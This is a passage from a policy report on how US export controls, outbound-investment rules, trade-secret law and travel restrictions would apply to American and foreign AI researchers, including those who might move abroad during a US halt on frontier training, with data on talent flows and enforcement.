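Suppose an American in Hangzhou adapts a large open model into a customer-service chatbot for an online retailer. BIS describes training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while optimising its output, which plausibly includes this kind of tuning. She would then be knowingly helping to train a model for a Chinese company, but she does not need a licence because nothing suggests that the model is for a weapon or an intelligence service.

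If her employer were on the Entity List, that would not change by itself, because the list limits what she could send or bring to the company and does not forbid her to work there. But if the company was listed for helping the Chinese military, the listing would be a warning to find out what kind of help it gave.

She may face a bigger risk from the hardware. On the same day as its policy statement, BIS warned about advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) explains that BIS presumes the makers of such chips broke US export rules by producing them. Under General Prohibition 10, a person who knows of such a violation may not use, buy, finance or service the item. If the retailer tunes its chatbot on Ascend chips, she could break this rule by running the job on them, even if the chatbot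 is harmless. BIS tells people to confirm with the supplier that the chips had US authorisation, which a Chinese supplier is unlikely to be able to show. BIS has promised not to act against people who obtain a chip solely to analyse what it can do.

### Advising a laboratory with military contracts

An American consultant advises a Beijing laboratory on how to train language models, and he has read in the Chinese press that the laboratory has contracts with the People's Liberation Army. Under the current rules, whether he may keep advising the laboratory depends on which part of the army is buying and for what purpose.

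If the contract is for software that manages supplies at army hospitals, section 744.6 does not apply, because the army is a military user and the section covers only military-intelligence users. If the contract is for sorting satellite photographs for the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, the adviser needs a licence, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. He also needs a licence if the laboratory's model helps to design missiles, and BIS must refuse the licence if his advice would make a "material contribution" to the missiles. If his advice concerns a weapon directly, he would probably need the State Department's permission as well or instead.

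The harder and probably more common case is a laboratory that trains one general model and sells it to everyone. If the consultant helps improve the model's reasoning and knows that the Intelligence Bureau is a customer, his advice "may assist or benefit" the bureau. The condition in the policy statement is also met, so he needs a licence even if the bureau accounts for 1% of the laboratory's sales. If he has only heard that the army is a customer, officials would have to show that he was aware of a high probability that the intelligence branch was involved, or that he avoided finding out.

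### Servicing chip tools

For chip-making machines, the answers depend much less on what the American knows about the final use than on his employer and the plant. In the table, he is a US citizen working in China, the machine is foreign-made and falls outside the ordinary export rules, and a Chinese company owns the plant.

| What the American does | Licence under the chip branch |
|---|---|
| Repairs an etching machine at an advanced plant, for a Chinese toolmaker | Needed |
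| Does the same repair as an employee of a Dutch toolmaker | Not needed |
| Freelances at the plant for a Dutch firm and a Malaysian one | Needed for the Malaysian firm's work only |
| Repairs a machine at a plant that he knows makes only older chips | Not needed |
| Repairs a machine on the US control list, at a plant whose output he cannot determine | Needed |
| Maintains equipment that only packages finished chips | Not needed |
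| Approves the delivery of a machine to an advanced plant, as a manager at the Chinese toolmaker | Needed |
| Prepares the invoice for that delivery | Not needed |

When a US person needs a licence to work with a Chinese plant, BIS presumes that it will refuse. It is more flexible if an uncontrolled machine would do the same job, since a refusal would then achieve little, and it takes existing contracts into account. An engineer who cannot work out what a plant makes may ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but BIS expects the engineer to check public information and market data first.

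Employees of the Dutch firm ASML are exempt only from the chip controls. An American there who knew that his work would help build a nuclear weapon in China would still need a licence.

### The proposals of 2024

In December 2022 Congress allowed BIS to control Americans' work for foreign military, security and intelligence services in general, and no longer for military intelligence alone. BIS proposed to use the new power in July 2024. Its main proposal would have required a licence for US persons to support three further groups:

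- the armed forces of arms-embargoed countries and of Macau;
- "military-production activity", meaning the work of making things for those forces;
- intelligence agencies, civilian ones included.

A companion proposal dealt with foreign security services. Under the proposed rules, the consultant would have needed a licence to advise on hospital supplies, because the army would be the user. An American working on any general model that a Chinese laboratory sold to the army would have faced a similar requirement. For AI, this would have been the largest extension of section 744.6 since it began, because sales to the military are far more common than sales to its intelligence branch.

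BIS also proposed to narrow the meaning of support by excluding administrative services, work that the State Department already controls and certain work for the US government. For the new military and intelligence controls, it would also have excluded the ordinary business of shipping lines and airlines. Carriers would have remained liable for moving goods for weapons of mass destruction, as they have been since 1991.

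Comments on the proposal closed on 27 September 2024. BIS last amended section 744.6 on 16 January 2025, and in August 2026 the section still covered only military intelligence, so BIS had not adopted the wider controls by then. The 2024 proposal reserved section 744.24 for intelligence agencies, but in November 2026 BIS gave that number to a new rule about data centres. This is a weak sign that BIS has no immediate plan to adopt the controls in their original form, because an agency can easily renumber a proposal. This administration or the next could still use the power that Congress granted.

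### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The new section 744.24 deals with Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries instead of importing them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 2026) requires whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips to get a licence, including the owner or operator of a foreign data centre that starts selling large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. This duty doesn't depend on nationality, so an American and a Norwegian who each run a data centre in Oslo have the same obligations. The changes BIS lists when introducing the rule include no new duty for US persons.

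Before this rule, BIS had taken the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Even then, an American who sold cloud computing to a Chinese missile designer needed a licence under section 744.6, as he would now, because he was performing a service that he knew might assist the missile.

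The same rule repealed a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced AI models. BIS had never enforced the control, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists among the provisions BIS removed.

### Safety work

Section 744.6 contains no exception for work that makes AI safer. Suppose an American specialist tests a Chinese laboratory's model for signs that it deceives its users, knowing that the Intelligence Bureau will use the model. Her testing is a service that may benefit the bureau, because a model that does not deceive its users is more useful to it. Her motive is irrelevant. She could apply for a licence, but BIS would begin with a presumption of refusal.

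A US person needs neither a licence nor an exception to work with a laboratory that has no connection with weapons or military intelligence. This covers most safety work in China today and nearly all of it in Europe.

US persons can also help foreign developers by publishing. The chip branch expressly excludes published information and the results of fundamental research, which broadly means research that scientists intend to share openly. The weapons branch has no such wording, but in its 2024 proposal the Bureau of Industry and Security said that exempting these activities was its "longstanding policy" for all the controls on US persons. It proposed to write the policy into the definition of support, and that part of the proposal has not taken effect either. An American who publishes a method for detecting deception in AI models can therefore expect no trouble if Chinese laboratories adopt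 it, including laboratories that work for the military. Her legal position would be much less certain if one of those laboratories hired her to apply the method to its own model.

US government employees, and contractors working for an agency, may support a military-intelligence user if they do so as part of an authorised federal program. The US government could therefore send testers to examine a Chinese military model under an agreement with Beijing, while a private safety institute in California would need a BIS licence to run the same tests.

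## Researchers who change countries

Suppose Congress halts large training runs and three engineers on the same San Francisco team resign. One is a US citizen, one is a South Korean with a green card, and one is a Chinese citizen on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers. All three take jobs at a Beijing company that trains large language models and has no known military customers.

If the halt covered only computation inside the United States, none of the three would break it by running the same experiments in Beijing. Their other duties under American law would depend partly on their nationality and partly on what they know.

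A US citizen is a US person wherever she lives. She would need a licence for the weapons, military-intelligence and advanced-chip work that section 744.6 restricts, and the Treasury program would limit her private investments. Neither set of rules would stop her from training commercial models.

The green-card holder has the same duties for as long as he is a permanent resident. He can give up that status by filing a form, and he may also lose it if he lives abroad so long that officials conclude he has abandoned his American home. The citizen would have to renounce her nationality before a consular officer, and she could almost never get it back. If someone worth more than $2 million gives up citizenship, or a green card held for about eight years, the United States taxes most of their unrealised gains as if they had sold everything they own. Many senior AI researchers are rich enough to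 owe that tax.

The Chinese engineer stops being a US person when he leaves the country, but some duties go with him.

| Duty after the move to Beijing | US citizen | Green-card holder | Chinese citizen on a work visa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury limits on private investments | Continues | Continues until he loses residence | Ends |
| Licences for weapons, military-intelligence and chip work | Continues | Continues until he loses residence | Ends |
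| Licences for passing on controlled US technology | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Criminal law on trade secrets, for acts in China | Applies | Applies | Applies if some step took place in the United States |
| Confidentiality agreement with the old employer | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Non-compete clause signed in California | Void | Void | Void |

### Controlled technology and deemed exports

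The export rules apply to American technology no matter who holds it. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a person exports an item by taking it out of the country "in any manner", so carrying a laptop full of controlled design files abroad counts. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export, even if no one leaves the country.

BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release to include oral and written exchanges of technology with a foreign person, in the United States or abroad, and any inspection that reveals the technology. BIS treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. The State Department's stricter arms rules count every country where the person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident. If the Chinese engineer had become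 a Canadian citizen, BIS would treat him as Canadian, but the State Department would still count China.

Suppose the San Francisco laboratory was helping a supplier design an advanced AI chip. It could discuss the design freely with the citizen and the green-card holder, but it would have needed a licence to discuss controlled parts of it with the Chinese engineer, and it probably kept him off the project instead. After moving to Beijing, all three would need a licence to explain those parts to a Chinese colleague, because the technology is still American.

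Most of what the team knows is how to train models, including how to clean the data and rescue a run that is going wrong. The export rules control chips and chip-making in great detail but barely cover these methods, and BIS repealed its control on the weights of advanced models in November 2026. Deemed-export rules therefore probably protect only a small part of the knowledge a foreign frontier developer would want.

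BIS's definition of release in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) included the use abroad of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States". BIS has since dropped that wording, so release now depends on whether someone reveals controlled technology to a foreign person. Under this definition, an engineer who uses ten years of experience in California to make a good decision in Beijing has not released anything.

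These controls do not cover published information, so once a laboratory has put a training method on a public website, anyone may explain it to anyone. They also do not cover fundamental research, as long as the researchers have not accepted restrictions on publishing for commercial or national-security reasons. Most unpublished work at frontier developers does not meet this condition, because their staff have agreed to keep it confidential. A university group working on the same question would usually meet it.

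A halt could make this exclusion more important. A company that can no longer use a method at home has less reason to keep it secret, and if the company publishes it, foreign developers can learn the method without hiring anyone.

### Trade secrets and contracts

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because rivals do not have it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A frontier developer's unpublished methods, model weights and records of failed experiments would normally qualify, but an engineer's general skill and experience do not.

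Federal law makes stealing trade secrets a crime and lets the owner sue. The criminal law covers conduct abroad by citizens and permanent residents, and by anyone else who took a step towards the theft in the United States. If the Chinese engineer copied files to a private account in San Francisco and opened them in Beijing, prosecutors could charge him. If he copied nothing and only remembers which experiments failed, a case would be much harder to bring, although the law still treats a memorised secret as a secret.

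His old employer could not easily stop him from taking the job. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal judge may not prevent someone from taking a new job. The judge can attach conditions to the job, but only on evidence that the person threatens to misuse trade secrets, not merely that the person knows them. California's courts also reject the "inevitable disclosure" argument that an employee cannot do the new job without using the old employer's secrets.

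California is unusual in banning nearly all non-compete clauses, which forbid an employee to join a rival for some period after leaving. The ban dates from 1872, and in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008) the state's supreme court refused to allow even narrow ones. Since 2024 the ban has applied wherever the employee signed the contract, and employees can sue a company that tries to enforce such a clause. England enforces reasonable non-competes. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some staff in London to non-competes of up to a year, on full pay. A researcher in the company's California offices could have joined a competitor immediately.

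Confidentiality agreements are valid in California, and all three engineers would have signed one. But in 2020 a state appeals court refused to enforce one so broad that it would have kept a trader out of his whole industry. A laboratory therefore could not get around the ban by defining everything its engineers know as confidential.

All these rights belong to the company. A halted laboratory would probably defend its secrets because it would need them if the halt ended. But it could also license them to a foreign developer, or decline to sue a team that left with its approval. In either case, the government could not use trade-secret law to keep the knowledge in the United States.

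### Stopping people from leaving or speaking

Since *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court has treated foreign travel as part of the liberty that the Fifth Amendment protects. In that case it ruled that the State Department could not refuse passports to suspected Communists without authority from Congress. Congress had already barred members of Communist organisations from using passports, but the Court struck down that law in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964) because it applied to every member regardless of what they knew or why they wanted to travel.

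The government has won narrower cases. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965) the Court allowed it to refuse passports for travel to Cuba, because the refusal depended on the destination, not the traveller's beliefs. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981) the Court let it revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was travelling the world to expose American agents. The majority thought that conduct threatening national security could justify the revocation.

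A law barring everyone who had ever worked at a frontier developer from leaving the country would look much like the law in *Aptheker*. An order against one engineer, based on evidence that she was taking dangerous secrets to a hostile government, would look more like *Agee*. Most departures during a halt would fall between these cases. Unlike Agee, an engineer who wants to train models in Paris is not exposing spies, and a court would have to decide whether helping a friendly country's company can threaten national security at all.

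Congress could restrict researchers' work for foreign developers without restricting their travel. It took this approach with former intelligence officers in 2022, when it barred many of them from working for foreign governments for 30 months after leaving service. Restricting researchers' work would raise a constitutional problem because advising a foreign company consists largely of speech.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that export licensing of encryption source code unconstitutionally restrained speech. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which voided the panel's ruling, and the government relaxed its rules before any final decision. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, without deciding whether the licensing rules were valid.

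The strongest precedent for a restriction on work is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even advice on peaceful methods, and stressed that people could still speak independently in the groups' favour. By analogy, Congress could forbid an engineer to work under a foreign developer's direction while leaving her free to publish. But the Court relied heavily on the danger of terrorism and on the government's list of terrorist groups, and a developer like Mistral is very different from the groups on that list.

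Non-citizens have less protection. Regulations in the eCFR let officers stop a foreigner from leaving if the departure would be "prejudicial to the interests of the United States". The State Department's parallel rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), listed grounds for doing so and added a catch-all for cases "of a similar character". One long-standing ground covers foreigners whose scientific knowledge an enemy could use. As written, these powers apply to both the green-card holder and the Chinese engineer.

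Officials have used such powers against a scientist before. In 1950 they stopped Qian Xuesen, a rocket researcher at the California Institute of Technology who had lost his security clearance, from sailing home to China. They kept him in the United States until 1955, when they let him go during talks with Beijing over American prisoners. Qian went on to lead China's missile program. Holding him delayed his work for China but also gave him a strong reason to leave.

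### Who has stayed and who has left

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started from an earlier random sample of 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the 675 authors, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. By 2025, 87 of those 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

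With only ten out of 100, sampling error alone would allow a true figure of about 5% to 17%. The study also classed institutions by where they were headquartered, so a researcher at an American company's Beijing office would count as having stayed. Even so, few researchers returned, considering that the six years included a pandemic and a trade war.

The few who returned to China had a large effect. Five became professors at leading universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and two founded start-ups. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in 2023.

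The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a much larger study by its China centre, covered more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. Of these, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022 the United States had led by 46% to 27%. The change came largely from people who never left China. The share of Chinese-educated researchers working in China rose from 57% to 69%, and the share of all researchers who earned their first degree in China rose from 46% to 57%.

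The United States still gained far more people than it lost. The study put the US net gain at 2,145 researchers and China's net loss at 1,729, with 30 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States for every American-educated one in China. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to one. These numbers compare where people took their first degree with where they work now, so they reflect decades of moves rather than one year's departures. A Chinese citizen who went to college in Ohio and then returned to Shanghai counts as an American-educated researcher in China.

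The career histories came from OpenReview, the conference's submission site, where researchers enter their own details (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). The sample also leaves out many of the people who matter most here, because the leading American developers publish little about their best models and researchers who stop publishing drop out of the data. This may explain part of the fall in the American share, and it means no public study directly follows the staff of frontier developers.

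Chinese-educated researchers made up 27% of researchers at American institutions in 2019 and 38% in 2022, according to surveys that Carnegie has since continued. The share rose another four points by 2025, which would put it at about 42%. Many of them will have become US citizens, so the figure overstates how many would be free of the US-person rules after moving abroad.

### The people behind DeepSeek

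DeepSeek's staff is the best documented of any leading Chinese developer's. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base*, compiled the careers of the 223 authors on the company's first five major papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. According to the Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston could confidently trace the backgrounds of 201 authors. Of those, 171 were at Chinese institutions and 15 were at American ones. Forty-nine of the 201 had held an American research post at some time, mostly for a year or less.

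By June 2026 DeepSeek had published two more major papers, and the pool had grown to 356 authors. In the Hoover Institution's update, 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Ten of the 31 people who appeared on all seven papers were in that group. The 80 authors with American experience had the highest average citation count, 4,108.

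The update also found that 70.3% of the authors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China. This rate does not apply to Chinese scientists in general, because everyone in the sample had helped write a DeepSeek paper, and people who do that are likely to live in China. Someone who left Beijing for Stanford and then joined OpenAI could not appear in the sample. Carnegie's finding that 87 in 100 stayed is a better guide to what Chinese researchers in America do.

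Johnston and Zegart also report that time spent in the United States did not predict who stayed. This finding is based on few people, since only 13 authors had spent five years or more there.

The DeepSeek data, by contrast, indicate that a Chinese company built models close to the American frontier without depending on defectors from American laboratories, since most of its staff had never worked in the United States. Experienced people may still speed up such a company, and the citation counts fit that, but citations measure reputation more directly than contribution.

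### Recent moves

Several senior researchers have gone to China since 2025. Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, where he became chief AI scientist, a move KrASIA covers in an article on Chinese researchers in the United States. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) lists departures across all sciences in the first half of the year, including a Nobel laureate and the creator of the first plant-identification app. Such lists help identify people who left, but they don't include those who stayed.

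China has worked hard to attract foreigners as well, introducing a visa for scientists and offering generous research grants, but The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports disappointing results.

Paris may be the more natural destination for people without family ties to China. The three founders of Paris-based Mistral had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta. Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, left at the end of 2025 and based his new start-up in Paris.

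Surveys suggest much larger departures than have happened. In March 2025 the journal *Nature* polled more than 1,600 researchers in the United States, and about 75% said they were considering leaving, according to RIETI, a Japanese research institute. Readers chose whether to respond, and unhappy researchers had more reason to do so.

### How scientists and firms reacted to earlier shocks

In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to charges against many scientists with Chinese connections. Several prosecutions collapsed, and the department ended the program in 2022. Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States near the end of that period, and 61% had thought about leaving. They also tracked scientists through the affiliations on their papers and found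 that departures of Chinese-born researchers rose by 75% after the Initiative began. About two-thirds of those who left went to China.

The Initiative cannot explain the whole increase, because it overlapped with the pandemic and Chinese universities were improving throughout. Over the same years, 87 of the 100 AI researchers in Carnegie's group stayed. The difference is probably due in part to their field, since a chemist could find a comparable laboratory in Shanghai by 2020, while the best-funded AI research was still in California.

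Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2019, Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to choose an American doctoral program, and those who came became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. They tended to go to other English-speaking countries instead. American restrictions may therefore send more people to countries such as Britain and Canada than to China.

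Companies can move jobs abroad without relocating workers. Glennon's earlier study used a cut in the yearly limit on H-1B visas, from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, and later lotteries that randomly selected which applications the government considered. Multinational firms that could not get visas hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. On average they added fewer than one worker abroad for every two visas they lost, but the most international firms added about nine for every ten.

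Glennon's result is probably the best evidence on how frontier developers would behave, because they already have research offices abroad. However, it concerns people whom the government kept out, and a halt would affect people already working in the United States. Moving an existing employee to Canada costs more than hiring someone who already lives there.

Stem-cell research is a closer parallel to a halt, because a government withdrew support from the work itself. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to existing cell lines. Roger Pedersen, a leading researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, left for Cambridge that year. Most of the field stayed. Private funding remained legal, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion of state funding. A binding halt on frontier training would prohibit the work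 regardless of who funded it.

### Beijing's limits on travel

Chinese engineers who go home may find it hard to leave again. In March 2025, Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, for fear of leaks and poaching (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*). By May 2026, officials had begun requiring some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval for any foreign trip (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). Beijing had long imposed such rules on researchers it considered sensitive and the heads of state-owned companies.

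Four months later, China extended the approval requirement to some families. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, says spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need permission even for short trips. Bloomberg's sources expect the list of people covered to grow.

China also has a published rule, a new regulation on entry and exit. The government announced it on 31 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), and it took effect on 15 September. Article 4, in a translation from Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, says officials may bar Chinese citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. For citizens who commit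 offences abroad that endanger national security, the ban lasts from six months to three years after their return, but the clause on technology sets no period.

The lawyers Song and Guan stress that officials need a violation to use the clause and cannot apply it to people merely because of their job or employer. The approvals Bloomberg describes go further, since they depend on how important a person's work is. Officials may be relying on the older exit law, which lets them stop people from leaving on national-security grounds.

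Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that the terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company, found no detailed rules and no reported use of the technology clause by 6 November.

Chinese officials could also use Beijing's 2026 outbound investment rules, which cover sending technical experts abroad, to stop a foreign company from moving a team of Chinese engineers out of the country.

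These limits probably discourage some researchers from returning to China. For a researcher in San Francisco with a child at an American school, taking a senior post in Beijing might mean the whole family has to stay there. The risk is smaller for a junior engineer, at least at first. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious young people in China might leave early, before they become important enough to need permission, and some could end up working for developers in Europe or the Gulf.

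### What a halt would change

Researchers stayed in the United States while it offered the largest training runs. Sheehan and Zhuang argue that China now attracts people partly because they can do frontier work there, which few could a decade ago. A US halt would end that work in the United States but not in China. Carnegie's 87% retention rate comes from a period when the United States had frontier work and China had little, so it may be a poor guide to how many people would stay during a halt.

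The surveys and the record of the China Initiative suggest that most people would not move quickly. They have mortgages, friends, and partners with careers, and many do not speak Chinese. OpenAI's training pause in the autumn of 2026 lasted about four weeks, which is too short to show what engineers would do if they expected a ban to last for years.

A small outflow could still be large for a foreign developer. Suppose 2,000 people at American laboratories know how to run a frontier training project. Carnegie's group lost 13 of 100 members in six years, or about 2.3% a year. At that rate, 46 of the 2,000 would leave each year. If a halt multiplied the rate by ten for one year, 460 would leave, more than the 356 people who have ever signed one of DeepSeek's major papers. The 2,000 and the tenfold increase are guesses, but they show that enough researchers could leave to staff a new laboratory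 even if most stayed.

Which researchers left would matter more than how many did. Only 31 people appear on all seven of DeepSeek's papers. If a team that had already trained a frontier model moved together, its members would bring shared working habits that no single recruit could. California law makes such a group move easier because the state's courts are wary of clauses that stop former employees from recruiting colleagues.

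The new employer would still need chips, so a laboratory in Beijing that already lacks computing power would gain less from 100 more engineers than a laboratory in the Gulf with a new data centre. People who left during a halt might therefore go mostly to friendly countries with plenty of American chips, where neither the Treasury program nor section 744.6 would normally affect their work.

### What might keep researchers in place

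A halt on training above some level of compute would leave researchers plenty of work they could legally do. Laboratories could still run and improve existing models within the limit, train smaller ones, and study how models fail. Researchers who care about safety might prefer that to moving to a developer with no limits. Those who joined a laboratory to build the most capable system possible would be the hardest to satisfy.

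The best precedent for paying people to stay comes from the collapse of the Soviet Union, when Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills. The United States, Japan, Russia and the European Union set up a centre in Moscow that funded civilian projects for these scientists. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed 602 Russian scientists and found that about 20% would consider working in a country such as Iran or North Korea. Scientists who had received Western grants were less willing to do so. However, the survey measured only intentions, and the grants may not explain the difference, since better-connected scientists may have been more likely to win grants and less tempted to go. AI researchers earn far more than Soviet physicists did, so a similar program would cost much more per person.

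Companies in this industry usually use shares to retain staff, and Chinese AI and chip companies are doing the same, as Stan notes. A halt would make shares less effective in the United States, because a researcher with unvested shares has a reason to stay only while she expects them to be worth something, and a ban on the company's main project would probably cut their value. A laboratory could offer cash instead, perhaps on the model of DeepMind's paid leave in London. In California, the researcher would have to agree to stay on the payroll, since the laboratory could not forbid her to resign.

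Immigration status is the factor the government controls most directly. H-1B holders who lose their jobs have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. If halted laboratories dismissed staff, this rule would push out people whom other countries want to hire. The administration has also proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, which would discourage employers from replacing people who leave.

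Congress could instead let researchers from halted laboratories stay without a sponsor, or give them green cards. A green card would also make the Chinese engineer a US person, so if he later took a job in Beijing, the export and Treasury rules would apply to him there as long as he kept the card. He would still not need a licence to work on an ordinary commercial model.

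## How violations are found and punished

In the first 21 months of the Treasury program, investors filed about 100 notices, and Treasury fined one company $200,000 over a stake that cost less than $100,000. A single penalty could mean that investors obey the rules or that officials rarely detect violations. The export rules on US persons are even harder to police, because an American who gives technical advice in Beijing may leave no filing or shipment for officials to check.

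### How Treasury builds a case

If the San Francisco fund wrongly decides that it need not report its purchase in Singapore, Treasury has to learn about the deal some other way. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025), officials use public information, tips and material from other agencies, as well as investors' filings. Every American in a funding round has to file separately, so one investor's notice can reveal that another failed to file.

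Officials can ask an investor for documents and issue a subpoena if necessary. Before imposing a fine, Treasury expects to hear the investor's side. It then weighs the harm to national security, whether the investor was careless or acted on purpose, the seniority of the people who knew, and whether the investor tried to undo the deal. It can refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department.

An investor that discovers its own violation can report it to Treasury, which will count that in its favour if the report is voluntary and early. A company generally gets no credit if a third party has already told a US agency, or if one of its employees reported the deal without senior managers' approval. Managers who learn of a violation therefore have a reason to report it before an employee does. If an investor learns after closing of a fact it had missed, Part 850 requires it to file a notice, which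 may not earn credit either because it is mandatory.

### How BIS builds a case

Americans file no routine notices about working abroad. BIS hears from them only if they think they need a licence and apply for one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has more ways to check on goods. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it carried out 1,840 checks on users of American items in 73 countries, almost all of them after delivery, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It also made 705 detentions and 232 seizures. None of these methods would reveal that an American in Wuhan had repaired a foreign-made machine without a licence.

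Once investigators have evidence, they often send only a warning letter, as they did 455 times that year. In a more serious case, they may draft a charging letter and show it to the company or person, who can settle before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues it. If they refuse to settle, the final letter may allege more violations than the draft, and the fine may be higher, according to BIS penalty guidelines.

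The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also cut someone off from American goods. Its *Penalties* describes temporary orders of up to 180 days, which officials can issue without first hearing from the target, and orders of up to ten years after certain criminal convictions. A person under either kind of order may not take part in any transaction covered by the export rules, and others may not deal with them in one. This could be worse than a fine for a chip engineer, because so much of the industry's equipment falls under those rules.

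### The maximum penalties

| | Treasury program | Export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Civil fine, per violation | $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Criminal penalty | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, for wilful violations | Up to $1 million per violation and 20 years in prison |
| Other measures | An order to undo a banned deal or sell the stake | Loss of export privileges |

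The Treasury amounts come from the U.S. Treasury Department's *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) and the regulatory text in its *Penalties*. Agencies normally raise maximum civil penalties for inflation every January, but they did not in 2026 because the government shutdown in autumn 2025 prevented officials from publishing the price index used for the adjustment. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the White House budget office told agencies on 17 April to keep using the 2025 amounts.

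The maximum civil fine is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. If the San Francisco fund failed to report its $40 million purchase, it could be fined up to $80 million. The limit would be the same if the purchase were illegal, but then Treasury could also make the fund sell its shares.

A maximum fine based on the purchase price deters investors less when a company's value rises quickly. In May 2026, Moonshot sought a valuation about seven times its value in early 2024. An investor who made the same return on $40 million would gain almost $250 million on paper, about three times the maximum fine, before dilution from later share issues. For a banned investment on that scale, a forced sale and the risk of prison would matter more than the civil penalty.

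David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, also told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that his agency's fines "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026). The law on military exports allows up to $1.2 million per violation, about three times as much.

### The Amidi case

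Amidi, LLC is the parent of the organisation behind Plug and Play Tech Center, a Silicon Valley start-up accelerator. On 19 April 2025 one of Amidi's subsidiaries, a fund in China, invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The investment was legal, but Amidi had to report it within about a month because it controlled the fund, and it never sent a notice.

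Treasury imposed the $200,000 fine in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to its release, carried by Targeted News Service. Officials had found the deal through their regular monitoring of compliance and the market, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). On 29 November, Amidi was still the only entry on Treasury's list of enforcement actions.

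The fine was more than twice the investment and slightly over half the legal maximum, which is severe for failing to file a form about a deal Treasury would have allowed. The case also shows that officials can find a very small transaction by a Chinese fund and hold its American parent responsible. Other parents of foreign funds have probably checked their own records since.

One case cannot establish how often Treasury finds unreported deals, because nobody outside the government can tell roughly how many there were. That case would be half of the total if investors failed to report two deals in those 21 months, but 2% if they failed to report fifty. Treasury says it has been closely monitoring potentially illegal or unreported investments, so more penalties may follow.

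Investors have filed nearly five notices a month, covering chips and AI together. PitchBook counted fewer than three Chinese AI deals a month with any foreign investor in early 2026, and some of those investors were not American. The comparison is rough, because several investors may report the same deal and databases miss many small ones, but it gives no sign that investors are widely ignoring the duty to report.

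Amidi's fine is poor evidence about banned deals, where the temptation to break the rules is greater. Filing a notice takes a fund some legal work, and even a 1% chance of an $80 million fine would make that worthwhile. A fund that obeys a ban gives up the whole investment. Treasury has not announced a penalty against anyone for breaking a ban, which could be because such deals are rare, harder to detect, or slower to investigate.

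### Cases against individuals

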